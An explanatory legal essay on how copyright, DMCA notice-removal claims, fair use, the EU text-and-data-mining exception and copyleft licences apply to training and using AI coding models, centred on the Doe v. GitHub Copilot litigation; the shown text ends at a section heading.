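Judges Sidney Thomas, Eric Miller and Stanley Blumenfeld heard the case on 11 February 2026. According to Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear*, Miller told the programmers' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, that his clients had to show a "nonspeculative, realistic possibility" that Copilot would reproduce their content without credit. GitHub's lawyer, Chris Cariello, told the judges that "stripping is an act" and that the programmers had not explained how Copilot stripped anything. OpenAI's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, asked the court to go beyond a ruling on identicality and tell other courts that the DMCA contains no right of attribution. *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies* (Miller and Robertson, 2026) described a sceptical panel.

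### The ruling on Copilot's output

In an opinion by Judge Miller, the Ninth Circuit found that the programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. This is a modest victory, since a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the alleged facts are true. The finding is therefore not evidence that Copilot often reproduces obscure code. A programmer whose code is in only one repository might struggle to prove the same risk in court, because GitHub's 2021 study found no quotations of such code.

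The plaintiffs lost on what the panel called their "output" theory, that Copilot violates section 1202(b) when it supplies their code without the copyright management information (CMI). The judges held that Copilot and Codex, the OpenAI model behind it, do not remove CMI from a copy of an existing work but "create new works that never contained that information". Under the test quoted in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), future plaintiffs must allege that defendants removed or altered CMI from "copies of existing protected works". Alleging that a similar work lacks CMI is not enough without facts that show the CMI was removed.

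The court asked what the defendant had done to a notice, so the outcome did not depend on the identicality rule. How closely the two pieces of code matched was secondary. CCIA, which had backed the companies, acknowledges that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal and that the ruling is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code.

Similarity counts as evidence, yet it did not save a complaint that alleged "essentially verbatim" copies. One explanation is that similarity is useful when nobody knows how the copy was made. Suppose Lind's file appears on a competitor's website with her spelling mistakes intact and only the copyright line missing. The obvious inference is that someone copied the file and deleted the line. The programmers, by contrast, had themselves described Copilot as a model that predicts the "most statistically likely completion". On that description,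 the tool writes new text and has no notice to delete.

The weak point in the court's reasoning is the phrase "new works". A verbatim copy of Lind's 40 lines is new only as a piece of text. She would still have written all of it, and it could still infringe her copyright. The reasoning works only if section 1202 covers what happens to an existing copy, not whether a new copy should have carried a notice. The word "remove" supports that reading, but under it an author whose code a model has memorised gets no credit.

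The reasoning also produces different results for two coding agents that deliver the same program. One agent that Ding and colleagues tested wrote a program with 98.4% overlap without access to the original project. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, that figure alone would not show that anyone removed a notice. If an agent instead opened Lind's repository, copied her file and dropped the comment at the top, it would be much closer to the conduct that section 1202 plainly covers. Users can't always tell which has happened.

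Bersh (2026), a *Stanford Law Review* note written before the ruling, proposed a different limit. Courts would hold developers of language models liable under section 1202 only when an output exactly matched training data, because the removal is then clear and the developer could have prevented it. GitHub's filter for suggestions that match public code shows that developers can catch at least some exact matches. Under Bersh's rule, an exact copy of Lind's function without her notice could create liability, but a copy with one renamed variable could not. The Ninth Circuit's test is more favorable to developers in the first situation, because an exact match does not by itself establish removal. It could be less favorable in the second, because a plaintiff with direct evidence of deletion would not need an exact match.

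Mullin (2026), writing for EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision as a win for internet users and programmers. But it is a loss for programmers like Lind, because if Copilot outputs her function without her name, she can no longer base a claim on the missing name alone. She would have to register her copyright and sue for infringement, prove that someone deleted her notice from an actual copy, or claim that violating her licence was a breach of contract.

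### The question the court left open

The programmers' other argument on appeal was that the companies had deleted the notices when they prepared the code for training. The panel called this the "input" theory and declined to consider it because the programmers had forfeited it by not raising it properly in the trial court. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that, in the judges' view, they had not given the court enough notice of it. OpenAI had argued that the complaint contained no such allegation, and quoted Tigar's remark at an early hearing that the case "is not about training".

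Because the panel didn't rule on the input theory, other plaintiffs can still bring it, and it fits the wording of section 1202(b) much better. The OpenCoder team, for example, deleted notices from existing copies, so nobody would need to argue about whether a model "removes" anything when it predicts the next token. The theory might also cover a tool's output. If a tool reproduced code from files whose notices its developer had deleted, a plaintiff could argue that the developer was distributing copies while knowing that their CMI had been removed.

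Developers would still have a strong defence in the knowledge condition. The OpenCoder team gave technical reasons for the deletions. A plaintiff would have to show that the team also knew, or had reason to know, that the deletions would help or hide an infringement. If training on the code is fair use, the deletions hide no infringement in the training. Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that argument in June 2025 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by book authors. A plaintiff could reply that missing notices also hide infringement by the tool's users, who cannot know that a suggestion belongs to Lind. This reply would be stronger for a model that reproduces a lot of code.

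### The same claim in other cases

Raw Story, a news website, tried the input theory against OpenAI in New York, accusing it of removing CMI from articles before training ChatGPT on them. In November 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case for lack of standing because the publisher had not shown that the removal caused it any concrete harm. Raw Story appealed to the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, which set argument for 18 March 2026, according to the case tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World. In 2025 another New York judge let a similar claim by *The Intercept* go forward, and the programmers' lawyers relied on that decision in the *Appellants' Reply Brief*.

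The Copilot programmers had standing because they could point to a model reproducing their own work, but the Ninth Circuit found that this reproduction did not remove any notices. Raw Story alleged an actual removal, but could not persuade the judge that it had been harmed while its articles stayed inside the training data. The safest complaint would allege both that the developer deleted notices from the plaintiff's own files and that the model is likely to output what was in them. Few authors could easily gather this evidence, since most developers keep their training data and cleaning procedures secret.

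Anthropic cited the Copilot ruling the day after it came out, in a lawsuit that music publishers brought against it over song lyrics. One of the publishers' claims is that Anthropic removed CMI. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Judge Eumi Lee, who sits in the same district as Tigar, to consider the decision before a hearing set for 21 October 2026. The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind Lee's court. The Copilot ruling helps Anthropic most to the extent that the publishers' claim concerns lyrics that its model, Claude, outputs without credit. The Ninth Circuit has not resolved the claim if it concerns notices that Anthropic deleted before training.

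### What remains before Judge Tigar

Only the notice claim went to the Ninth Circuit, so the programmers still have two claims for breach of contract. LWN's *Judge dismisses majority of GitHub Copilot copyright claims* (2024) relays a description of one as alleging open-source licence violations and the other simply as breach of contract. Neither depends on the meaning of "remove". For the licence claim, the programmers need to show that the companies were bound by the licence terms and broke them, for instance by passing on a substantial portion of MIT-licensed code without its notice, whether somebody deleted the notice or a model never produced it.

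The remedy would be the harder part, because authors who give their code away have little loss to prove. They would benefit more from an order requiring the companies to credit them, but this would be hard to carry out because the tool often can't identify the author.

Under the usual federal rules, the programmers had until 30 September 2026 to ask the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and they have until 15 December to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, unless a court extends the time. By early December, news outlets had not reported a request for rehearing or a new ruling from Tigar. Four years after the programmers sued, no court has decided whether Copilot's makers broke any open-source licence.

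## Is it legal to train a model on open-source code?

No court has decided whether a developer infringes copyright by training a model on open-source code. The programmers who sued over Copilot did not claim that training infringed their copyright, and the main American rulings on training concern books and legal summaries. Those rulings suggest that the developer of a general coding model has a good but uncertain fair-use defence in the United States, and that the defence weakens as the model reproduces more of its training code. In the European Union, a statutory exception permits most training on public code unless the author has opted out.

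### When the licence matters

A developer needs a licence only for copying that the law doesn't already allow. If the law allows copying Lind's date function for training, the developer never has to accept the MIT licence, and so doesn't breach it by deleting her notice before training. Otherwise, the licence is the developer's only permission, and copying outside its conditions can be infringement.

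The common licences differ in how they treat private training copies. The GPL and Apache conditions apply when code is shared, so a developer who trained on such code on its own servers could argue that the licence allowed this, at least until it shared something that counts as a copy. The MIT licence is more permissive overall, but read literally, even a private training copy breaches it if the copyright and licence notice is missing. A judge might well find that reading too strict, since leaving the notice off a private copy misleads nobody.

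Lawyers argued about fair use of open-source code long before coding models existed. Oracle, which owned Java, sued Google for using Java code in its Android phone software, and in 2016 a jury found that this was fair use. Java was also available under the GPL, and Oracle's lawyer claimed that companies could now ignore that licence. Techdirt's *Oracle's Lead Lawyer Against Google Vents That The Ruling 'Killed' The GPL* (2016) disputed the claim. Fair use excuses only a particular use, so the GPL remained in force for every other one. Similarly, a company that ships Lind's function in an app could not rely on a ruling that a model developer could train on it.

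### The purpose of the copying

American judges weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair use: the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. For the first factor, they mainly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

The leading case on code is *Google v. Oracle*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, which names each ready-made function and specifies how to call it, for use in Android. It wrote its own implementing code, which carries out the functions. The justices assumed, without deciding, that copyright covered the declaring code, and held by six to two that Google's use was fair because it let programmers use their Java skills on a new platform.

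A model developer copies implementing code too, including all 40 lines of Lind's function, so *Google v. Oracle* does not settle whether training is legal. The decision does help developers, because it established that copying code to help people write new programs can be transformative.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic's training on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and had downloaded more than seven million from pirate sites, and Alsup ruled that it could not keep a permanent library of the pirated copies. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026.

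Anyone can download public repositories for free, so the piracy ruling has little relevance to them, though it could matter to a developer that trained on leaked proprietary code. Alsup's view of training is more relevant, but the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Anthropic's models gave users copies of their books, and he noted that such copies would have made it a different case. Coding models do sometimes give users copies of code they were trained on.

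Ross Intelligence, a start-up, lost the only appeal on AI training decided so far. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the Third Circuit's decision of 29 September 2026 as the first from a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court judgments. To train it, Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. They based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its research service, Westlaw. The trial judge found that they had copied 2,243 headnotes.

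Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and advertised against it at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the court looked past the training step to the finished product. Both Westlaw and Ross used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, although Ross's users never received a headnote.

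How far this carries over to code depends on how broadly a judge describes the purpose. Lind's library converts dates, while a coding model writes whatever its user requests, so their purposes seem different. But a judge could say that both supply programmers with working code they would otherwise write themselves, which would make the case more like Ross. The narrower description suits a general-purpose model better. If a company trained a model on one database's source code in order to sell a replacement for that database, the case would be much closer to Ross.

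Ross also relied on older software cases. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit allowed a game maker to copy Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, report that the judges doubted whether such cases helped Ross, because they involved reverse engineering of code. The developer of a coding model would not have that problem, since it does copy code, and much of what the model learns from that code is functional.

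The developer would still have to show that the copying was necessary. Accolade had to copy Sega's program to read it, whereas anyone can read Lind's function on a web page. According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit held that Ross had used the headnotes because they were convenient, when it could have written its questions from about ten million free judgments. A developer can reply that a model cannot learn from code it never processes. An author of GPL code might answer that developers could train only on permissively licensed code, as BigCode did. However, permissive licences have conditions too, so that code would not be a free substitute like the judgments Ross could have used.

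### The kind of work and the amount taken

Copyright gives functional works less protection than novels, so the second fair use factor usually favours people who copy code. In *Google v. Oracle* the justices placed declaring code further from the core of copyright than most software, which implies that implementing code has more protection. The US Copyright Office's 2025 report on generative AI training also treats code as more open to fair use than novels, films or music. The report does not bind judges, who seldom decide a case on this factor. Judge Alsup counted the factor against Anthropic but still found the training fair.

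Model developers copy whole repositories, while Google took only 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in the Java library. That difference may count against developers under the third factor, the amount copied, but a use can be fair even when it requires the whole work. Alsup accepted that Anthropic needed entire books. In April 2026, the Third Circuit itself accepted verbatim copying by UpCodes, a website that republishes technical standards written into building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the site's purpose was to show readers only what the law is.

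The two courts in Ross's case disagreed about this factor. Englund and Marino (2025) report in *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* that Judge Stephanos Bibas, who ruled against Ross at trial, counted the amount taken in Ross's favour because Ross had not shown the headnotes to the public. The appeals court counted the factor against Ross, although 2,243 headnotes are less than 0.01% of Westlaw's 28 million. According to Brinsa, the appeals court treated each headnote as a complete work and held that Ross had taken more than it needed.

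The disagreement matters for coding tools because many of them filter their output. Under Bibas's approach, a filter like GitHub's would be strong evidence for the developer because it limits what users receive. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a filter would count for less if the developer had no good reason to copy the code. The Copyright Office's report also gives developers some credit for such safeguards.

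Evidence about what models output has already affected the cases on books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also decided in June 2025, Meta had trained its Llama models on books from pirate libraries, but even tests designed to extract the plaintiffs' books produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. Microsoft cited similar evidence in September 2026 in New York, where authors and publishers are suing over its general assistant, also named Copilot. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*, reports that Microsoft's expert found 24 matching responses in 8.2 million conversations, and none for 202 of the 212 books at issue.

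Coding-model developers would have trouble matching those numbers. In GitHub's 2021 trial, Copilot quoted at a rate about 30 times higher. The comparison is rough, because the trial checked suggestions against all the Python code the model had trained on, while Microsoft's expert checked for a small set of books. The newer results from Ding and colleagues are more worrying for some developers, because a programmer whose code made up most of an agent's program would have a much better answer to a fair-use defence than the authors suing Meta had.

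### Harm to the author's market

The effect on the market would probably decide a case about code. An author can claim three kinds of harm: copies in the model's output that replace the original, lost fees for permission to train, and dilution, in which a model fills the market with new works that compete with the old ones.

Verbatim output of Lind's function would be the easiest harm to recognise, but she would have to show that it happens often enough to affect her. Judges disagree about whether lost training fees count as harm. Alsup and Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided *Kadrey*, both rejected them because every copier could have paid a fee, so the argument would defeat any fair-use defence. Bibas's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which revised his 2023 decision in the Ross case, counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*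 (2025), a law professor's critique, questions that step.

Mills reads the Third Circuit's ruling as barring fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reading looks too broad. According to Brinsa, the court found harm because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Even the rule Mills describes would do little for an author like Lind, who gives her code away and has never charged anyone for a training licence.

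Chhabria took dilution much more seriously than Alsup, who two days earlier had compared the concern to complaining that schools create competing authors by teaching children to write well. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution, but he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The Copyright Office accepts dilution as a kind of market harm in its report. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing the divergent rulings.

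Dilution is easy to see in software. A programmer who would once have installed Lind's library now gets a date function from a model in seconds. But the model's function usually does the same job with different code, and copyright doesn't give Lind control over the job. A novelist can at least argue that a flood of similar novels exploits her expression. With code, a judge would have to decide whether competition over function counts as market harm, and *Google v. Oracle* is a reason for caution about letting copyright control how programs work.

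Lind also has no sales to lose, though she could point to lost users, contributors or paid consulting work. The Federal Circuit acknowledged in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that authors who share their code for free can have economic interests in how others use it. A company that offers a program under the GPL and sells a commercial licence to customers who don't want copyleft terms would be a stronger plaintiff, because it could show a court its prices, customers and perhaps cancellations.

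In the table, "for" means that the judges counted the factor in favour of the company that copied.

| Case | What the company copied | Purpose | Kind of work | Amount | Market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Google v. Oracle* (2021) | 11,500 lines of Java declaring code | For | For | For | For | Fair |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) | Millions of whole books | For | Against | For | For | Training fair; pirated library not |
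| *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) | Whole books from pirate libraries | For | Against | For | For, since the authors had little evidence | Fair on the evidence |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026) | 2,243 headnotes | Against | Slightly for | Against | Against | Not fair |

People on both sides treat the Ross ruling as more than a dispute about headnotes. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. But the case differs greatly from one about a coding model. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists three differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's system generated nothing,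 the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross's product competed more directly with the original. The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the large AI cases are in California and New York. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026) says Ross intends to appeal.

### Infringement or breach of contract

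If a court found that training on Lind's code was not fair use, she would still have to show that the developer had exceeded the licence, and that this was copyright infringement rather than only a breach of contract. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* helps her because the Federal Circuit relied on the words "provided that" in the licence, and the MIT and Apache licences also state their terms as conditions.

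In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), World of Warcraft players had used software that played the game for them, in breach of its terms. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a term is copyright infringement only if the term concerns something copyright controls, such as copying or distribution. A requirement to keep a notice on every copy should easily meet that test, but a rule about what people may do with a program's output would have more difficulty.

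An author might prefer to sue for breach of contract. She would not have to register her copyright, and fair use, as a defence to infringement, would not automatically excuse a broken promise. But she would have to show that the developer had agreed to the licence. Under version 3 of the GPL, people accept the terms by modifying or "propagating" the program, and the licence defines both as acts that need copyright permission. A developer whose training was fair use would have done neither, so it would not have accepted the licence, and the contract claim would fail along with the infringement claim.

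She also has to overcome section 301 of the Copyright Act, which displaces state-law claims equivalent to copyright. Federal courts differ on when a contract claim is equivalent. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying song lyrics, because the promise not to copy was too close to copyright. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal judge in California allowed a contract claim under the GPL to proceed. Artifex offers its document software, Ghostscript, under the GPL or a paid licence, and it accused Hancom of using the software without complying with either. Copyright law alone does not impose the GPL's duty to share source. By the same reasoning, a promise to credit Lind should survive more easily than a promise not to copy her code.

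The money at stake depends on whether the author sells anything. Artifex could ask a jury to consider the price of its commercial licence, while Lind has no price to cite.

An infringement claim could bring much more, but only for authors who registered their copyright in time, and most open-source authors never register. Statutory damages, which start at $750 per work, are generally available only if the author registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Anthropic's book settlement paid roughly $3,000 a title and covered only registered books.

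Without registration, Lind could claim her actual loss and the developer's profits from her work. Her function is 400 tokens long, and the dataset the OpenCoder team used had about 960 billion tokens. If a court divided profits by the amount of text each author contributed, her share of a $1 billion profit would be about 42 cents. A judge could divide the money differently, but any method that reflects her contribution would yield very little. Jacobsen, who also gave his code away, did better because he had a single opponent, Katzer, who had put the code in a competing product. Katzer agreed to pay him $100,000 in a 2010 settlement.

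### The European exception

European copyright law has no general fair-use defence, so a developer needs a specific exception. The most important one is for text and data mining, in the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 allows anyone, including a company, to copy works they have lawful access to for this purpose, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.

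Article 3 gives universities and other research organisations an exception that authors cannot opt out of, but it does not cover the separate rights that EU law gives to owners of computer programs. Article 4 does cover those rights. A university that trains on source code may therefore have to rely on Article 4 and respect authors' opt-outs, even though it could ignore them when training on novels.

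Under Article 4, a rights holder opts out by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner", which for material on the public web means something like a machine-readable notice. A standard licence file almost certainly does not qualify. The MIT licence permits people to deal in the software "without restriction", which is nearly the opposite of a reservation, and the GPL and Apache licences don't mention mining. Some older code files have "All rights reserved" above a BSD licence, but that general statement about copyright does not expressly reserve mining, and the licence below it gives permission anyway.

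A plain-language ban in a project's documentation might not be enough either. In a dispute over a photograph in LAION, a dataset used to train image generators, a Hamburg trial court suggested in 2024 that such a ban could be machine-readable, because software can now interpret ordinary language. The city's higher regional court, however, found in December 2025 that the photo agency's written ban was not machine-readable in 2021, when LAION's makers copied the picture. As models improve, developers will find it harder to argue that written bans are unreadable to machines at the time of new copying.

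Authors on GitHub also can't use the usual method of turning away automated collectors, a file called robots.txt at the top of a website, because GitHub controls that file on its own site. Lind could put a reservation in her repository, but, like BigCode's opt-out, it would not cover copies in other projects.

An effective opt-out would not necessarily stop the training. It removes the exception, so the developer must rely on Lind's MIT licence, which allows copying as long as the notice remains. If she had used the GPL, the developer could still argue that the licence allows private copies without conditions. The opt-out is therefore more useful to authors who want their licence terms to apply than to those who want to ban training altogether. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs.

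### European rulings on memorised text

The mining exception covers copying works to analyse them, but a regional court in Munich ruled in November 2025 that it does not cover a model that retains the text. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The judges held that the models' weights contained the lyrics, that this was a reproduction under copyright law, and that the exception did not apply because storing a work is not analysing it. They also held OpenAI, not the users who had asked for the lyrics, responsible for their appearance in ChatGPT's answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

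If other courts adopt this reasoning, it could matter more for code than for lyrics. Models mostly memorise code that appears in many files, so a developer could lawfully train a model on a repository and still end up with a model that contains an infringing copy of its most popular functions. The licence would matter again for those functions, and a developer relying on the MIT licence would need to keep the notice with the model, which few do. The ruling would not help authors whose code the model had not memorised, and an author would first have to extract the code from the model to prove her case.

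A week earlier, a High Court judge in London had reached a different conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, holding that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's photographs. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because ChatGPT could reproduce the songs, while the London court made no comparable finding about the photographs. Getty had also dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. European authors will face the same difficulty, since developers often train their models in the United States.

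The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation binds courts in every member state, has not yet ruled on training. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v. Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles without permission. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges before they decide, gave his view on 3 November 2026. According to CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommended that the court refuse to answer the two questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which the publisher's special right covers.

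Advocate General Szpunar advised the court to leave the questions about training to a later case, but he discussed them anyway. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, takes the position that training involves acts of reproduction, so a developer needs an exception. He also concludes that the mining exception does not conflict with the general limits that EU law places on exceptions. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *In Like Company v Google, Advocate General Szpunar argues that AI training*, summarises his view as placing AI training generally within the mining exception. This is good news for companies that train on public code in Europe, but Szpunar warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional, and the judges are not bound by his opinion.

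Szpunar was less favourable to chatbots that fetch articles while answering a question. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports Szpunar's view that a chatbot can breach publishers' rights by giving answers that let readers skip the article, or by getting past a paywall. Software authors do not have the press publishers' right, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them directly. But a coding agent that opens Lind's repository and copies her lines into a user's project also fetches a work to answer a request, and its developer could not easily defend that copy as part of training.

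## Do copyleft and no-training clauses bind model developers?

Some open-source authors argue that copyleft passes from code to any model trained on it, so the developer must release the model, or the code the model writes, under the same licence. No court has accepted this argument. It is weakest against companies that keep their models on their own servers, which are the ones its supporters most want to reach, and it fails where the law already allows the training. Some authors and researchers have therefore written licence terms that address AI directly, but a program whose licence bans training no longer meets the definition of open source.

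### From GPL code to a GPL model

If Lind had published her date function under version 3 of the GPL instead of the MIT licence, any program containing it would also have to carry the GPL when shared. Some argue that the same rule applies to the weights of a model trained on it. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that code models can count as derivatives of their training data. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) says that strong copyleft would arguably extend to the model, the training code and any new data, while a weaker licence such as the LGPL would require developers to share only what they had modified.

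Under the GPL's definitions, the argument works only if the weights copy or adapt some of Lind's function, that copying needed her permission, and the developer gives other people a copy of the weights. If the training is fair use, the argument fails because the copying then didn't need her permission. Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025) concludes that the argument is not settled law.

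### What the weights contain

A Munich court found song lyrics in ChatGPT's weights and a London court found no photographs in an image generator, but neither case involved code. In *Is it free software?* (2026), a discussion that rfontana started on the Linux news site LWN, a reader called taladar described two extremes. One is a one-bit "model" that records whether a text has an odd or even number of characters, which copies nothing. The other is really a folder of the training files with a program that returns random passages, so it copies everything.

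Most coding models are closer to the first extreme for most of their training data. OpenCoder has 8 billion parameters and was trained on a dataset of 960 billion tokens. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the model has about 0.13 bits of storage per token. At that rate, Lind's 400 tokens would get 53 bits, enough for about seven letters of plain text. But a model doesn't divide its capacity equally among tokens, and it can store an almost perfect copy of a function that hundreds of projects have pasted in.

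A model can also be close to the second extreme. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, describes a small model that its author trained to memorise and output version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, released in 1994. The model has 5 million parameters for about 176,000 lines of code, or 28 parameters per line, while OpenCoder has roughly one parameter for every 12 lines. It would be hard to argue that the small model isn't a copy of the kernel.

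A court could therefore find that a model's weights contain a copy of one function but not of another. Even one copy could have large consequences, because the GPL applies to the "entire work, as a whole". The developer might have to retrain the model, since nobody can reliably remove a single function from billions of weights the way a programmer can delete and replace an infringing file in an ordinary program.

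It is also unclear what releasing a model under the GPL would involve. The licence defines source code as the "preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". Programmers modify a program by editing its text, but they can modify a model by training its weights further, without the original data. According to The Drop Times' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*, Masayuki Hatta argues in a paper that copyleft relied on a stable relationship between source code and the program built from it. A model's behaviour also depends on its data, settings and hardware. If the source included the training data, the developer would have to publish millions of files that it may have no right to share.

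Incompatible licences cause a further problem. The Linux kernel is under version 2 of the GPL only, and nobody may combine its code in one work with code under version 3. If a model were a derivative of everything in its training data, a developer that had trained on both could not lawfully distribute it under either version and would have to withdraw it. Even without this conflict, breaking the GPL does not automatically put the infringer's work under it. Courts usually order an infringer to stop and pay damages, and the infringer can choose whether to release its own work.

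### Who receives a copy

Users of Claude or ChatGPT send text to a company's server and get text back. Since they don't receive a copy of the weights, a company could train on GPL code and keep the weights on its servers without having to give its users the source code, even if a court held that the weights were a modified version of that GPL code.

The AGPL closes this gap for ordinary programs. If Lind had used the AGPL and a court found that the weights were a modified version of her function, section 13 would require the company to offer the corresponding source to everyone who used the model online. But section 13 does not establish that the weights contain her code or that the training needed a licence. The clause is easier to apply to output. Terms.Law gives the example of a company that puts AGPL snippets from a model into the code behind its own web service. That company, not the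 model's developer, would have to offer its users the source.

The copyleft argument is therefore stronger against developers that publish their weights than against those that publish nothing. Its critics expect companies to respond by excluding copyleft code or disclosing less about their data, which would not help free software. Supporters can fairly reply that the GPL exists to protect users' freedom, whether or not it increases the amount of shared code, but a company that keeps its weights private can ignore that reply.

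### What the model writes

Even if a model's weights were subject to the GPL, the code it produces usually would not be. GPL version 3 covers a program's output only if the output, "given its content", is itself a covered work. Bison, a GNU tool that writes parsers, copies parts of its own code into every parser it produces, so its license includes an exception that lets people use those parsers in proprietary programs. A model would likewise be passing on GPL code if it copied Lind's function into its answer, but not if it wrote a different date function. As rfontana pointed out, a model could be a derivative of GPL code without its output being one, and vice versa.

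Model-generated code may also have no copyright to license. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that only a natural person can be an author, with the UK and Ireland as outliers. If a model wrote a function with too little human input, nobody could enforce the GPL on the new parts, but Lind could still enforce her copyright in any of her lines it contained.

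### Where the main free-software groups stand

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, wants companies to release their models but has not sued to force them. In March 2026 it announced that Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of the FSF's founder, Richard Stallman. The FSF holds a copyright in the book and publishes it under a copyleft licence for documents. According to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, it urged Anthropic to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, its settings and the source code. The FSF said that if it joined a lawsuit like *Bartz v. Anthropic* and found its licence violated, it "would certainly request user freedom as compensation".

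The headline overstates the FSF's demand, which was conditional. Judge Alsup had already found the training in *Bartz* to be fair use, and the settlement concerned pirated copies. One Slashdot reader noted that only Anthropic has the weights, so no user has received a copy that would let them ask for the source. The FSF's request makes more sense as a statement of what it considers fair than as a prediction of what a court would order. FOSS Force quotes the FSF's view that a machine-learning application isn't free unless all its training data is free too, though Kooyman and Siewicz, in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, called the criteria a work in progress.

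The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects and enforces copyleft, is more cautious about the law. Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* treats the licensing effects of training as undecided and warns against concluding that models are "copyright-washing-machines that ruin copyleft". It is more definite about the code a user gives a model. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a GPL project must license the fix under the GPL, whatever the model was trained on.

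The Conservancy also recommends putting copyleft licences on new code written with AI, since every widely used model was trained on copyleft code and courts will take years to decide the legal consequences. A copyleft licence is a sensible precaution against a claim by a GPL author, but it is a less reliable way to control how others use the code, because AI output may not be protected by copyright. It also can't resolve conflicts between copyleft licences.

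The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, has focused on which models count as "open source". Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires developers to release the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and detailed information about the training data, but not the data itself. A contributor to the OSI's forum defended this choice on the grounds that copyright often prevents developers from republishing what they trained on.

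The small kernel model was built to attack this approach. It met an early draft of the definition even though it was released under the MIT licence and reproduces GPL code. This exposes a weakness in the label, but the label does not change the kernel's licence. A user who extracted the kernel from the model and shipped it in a router would still have to follow the GPL. Developers who want to comply have little guidance. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that people still debate how OSI-approved licences apply to weights, and that leading models use their own licences.

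### Licences written with AI in mind

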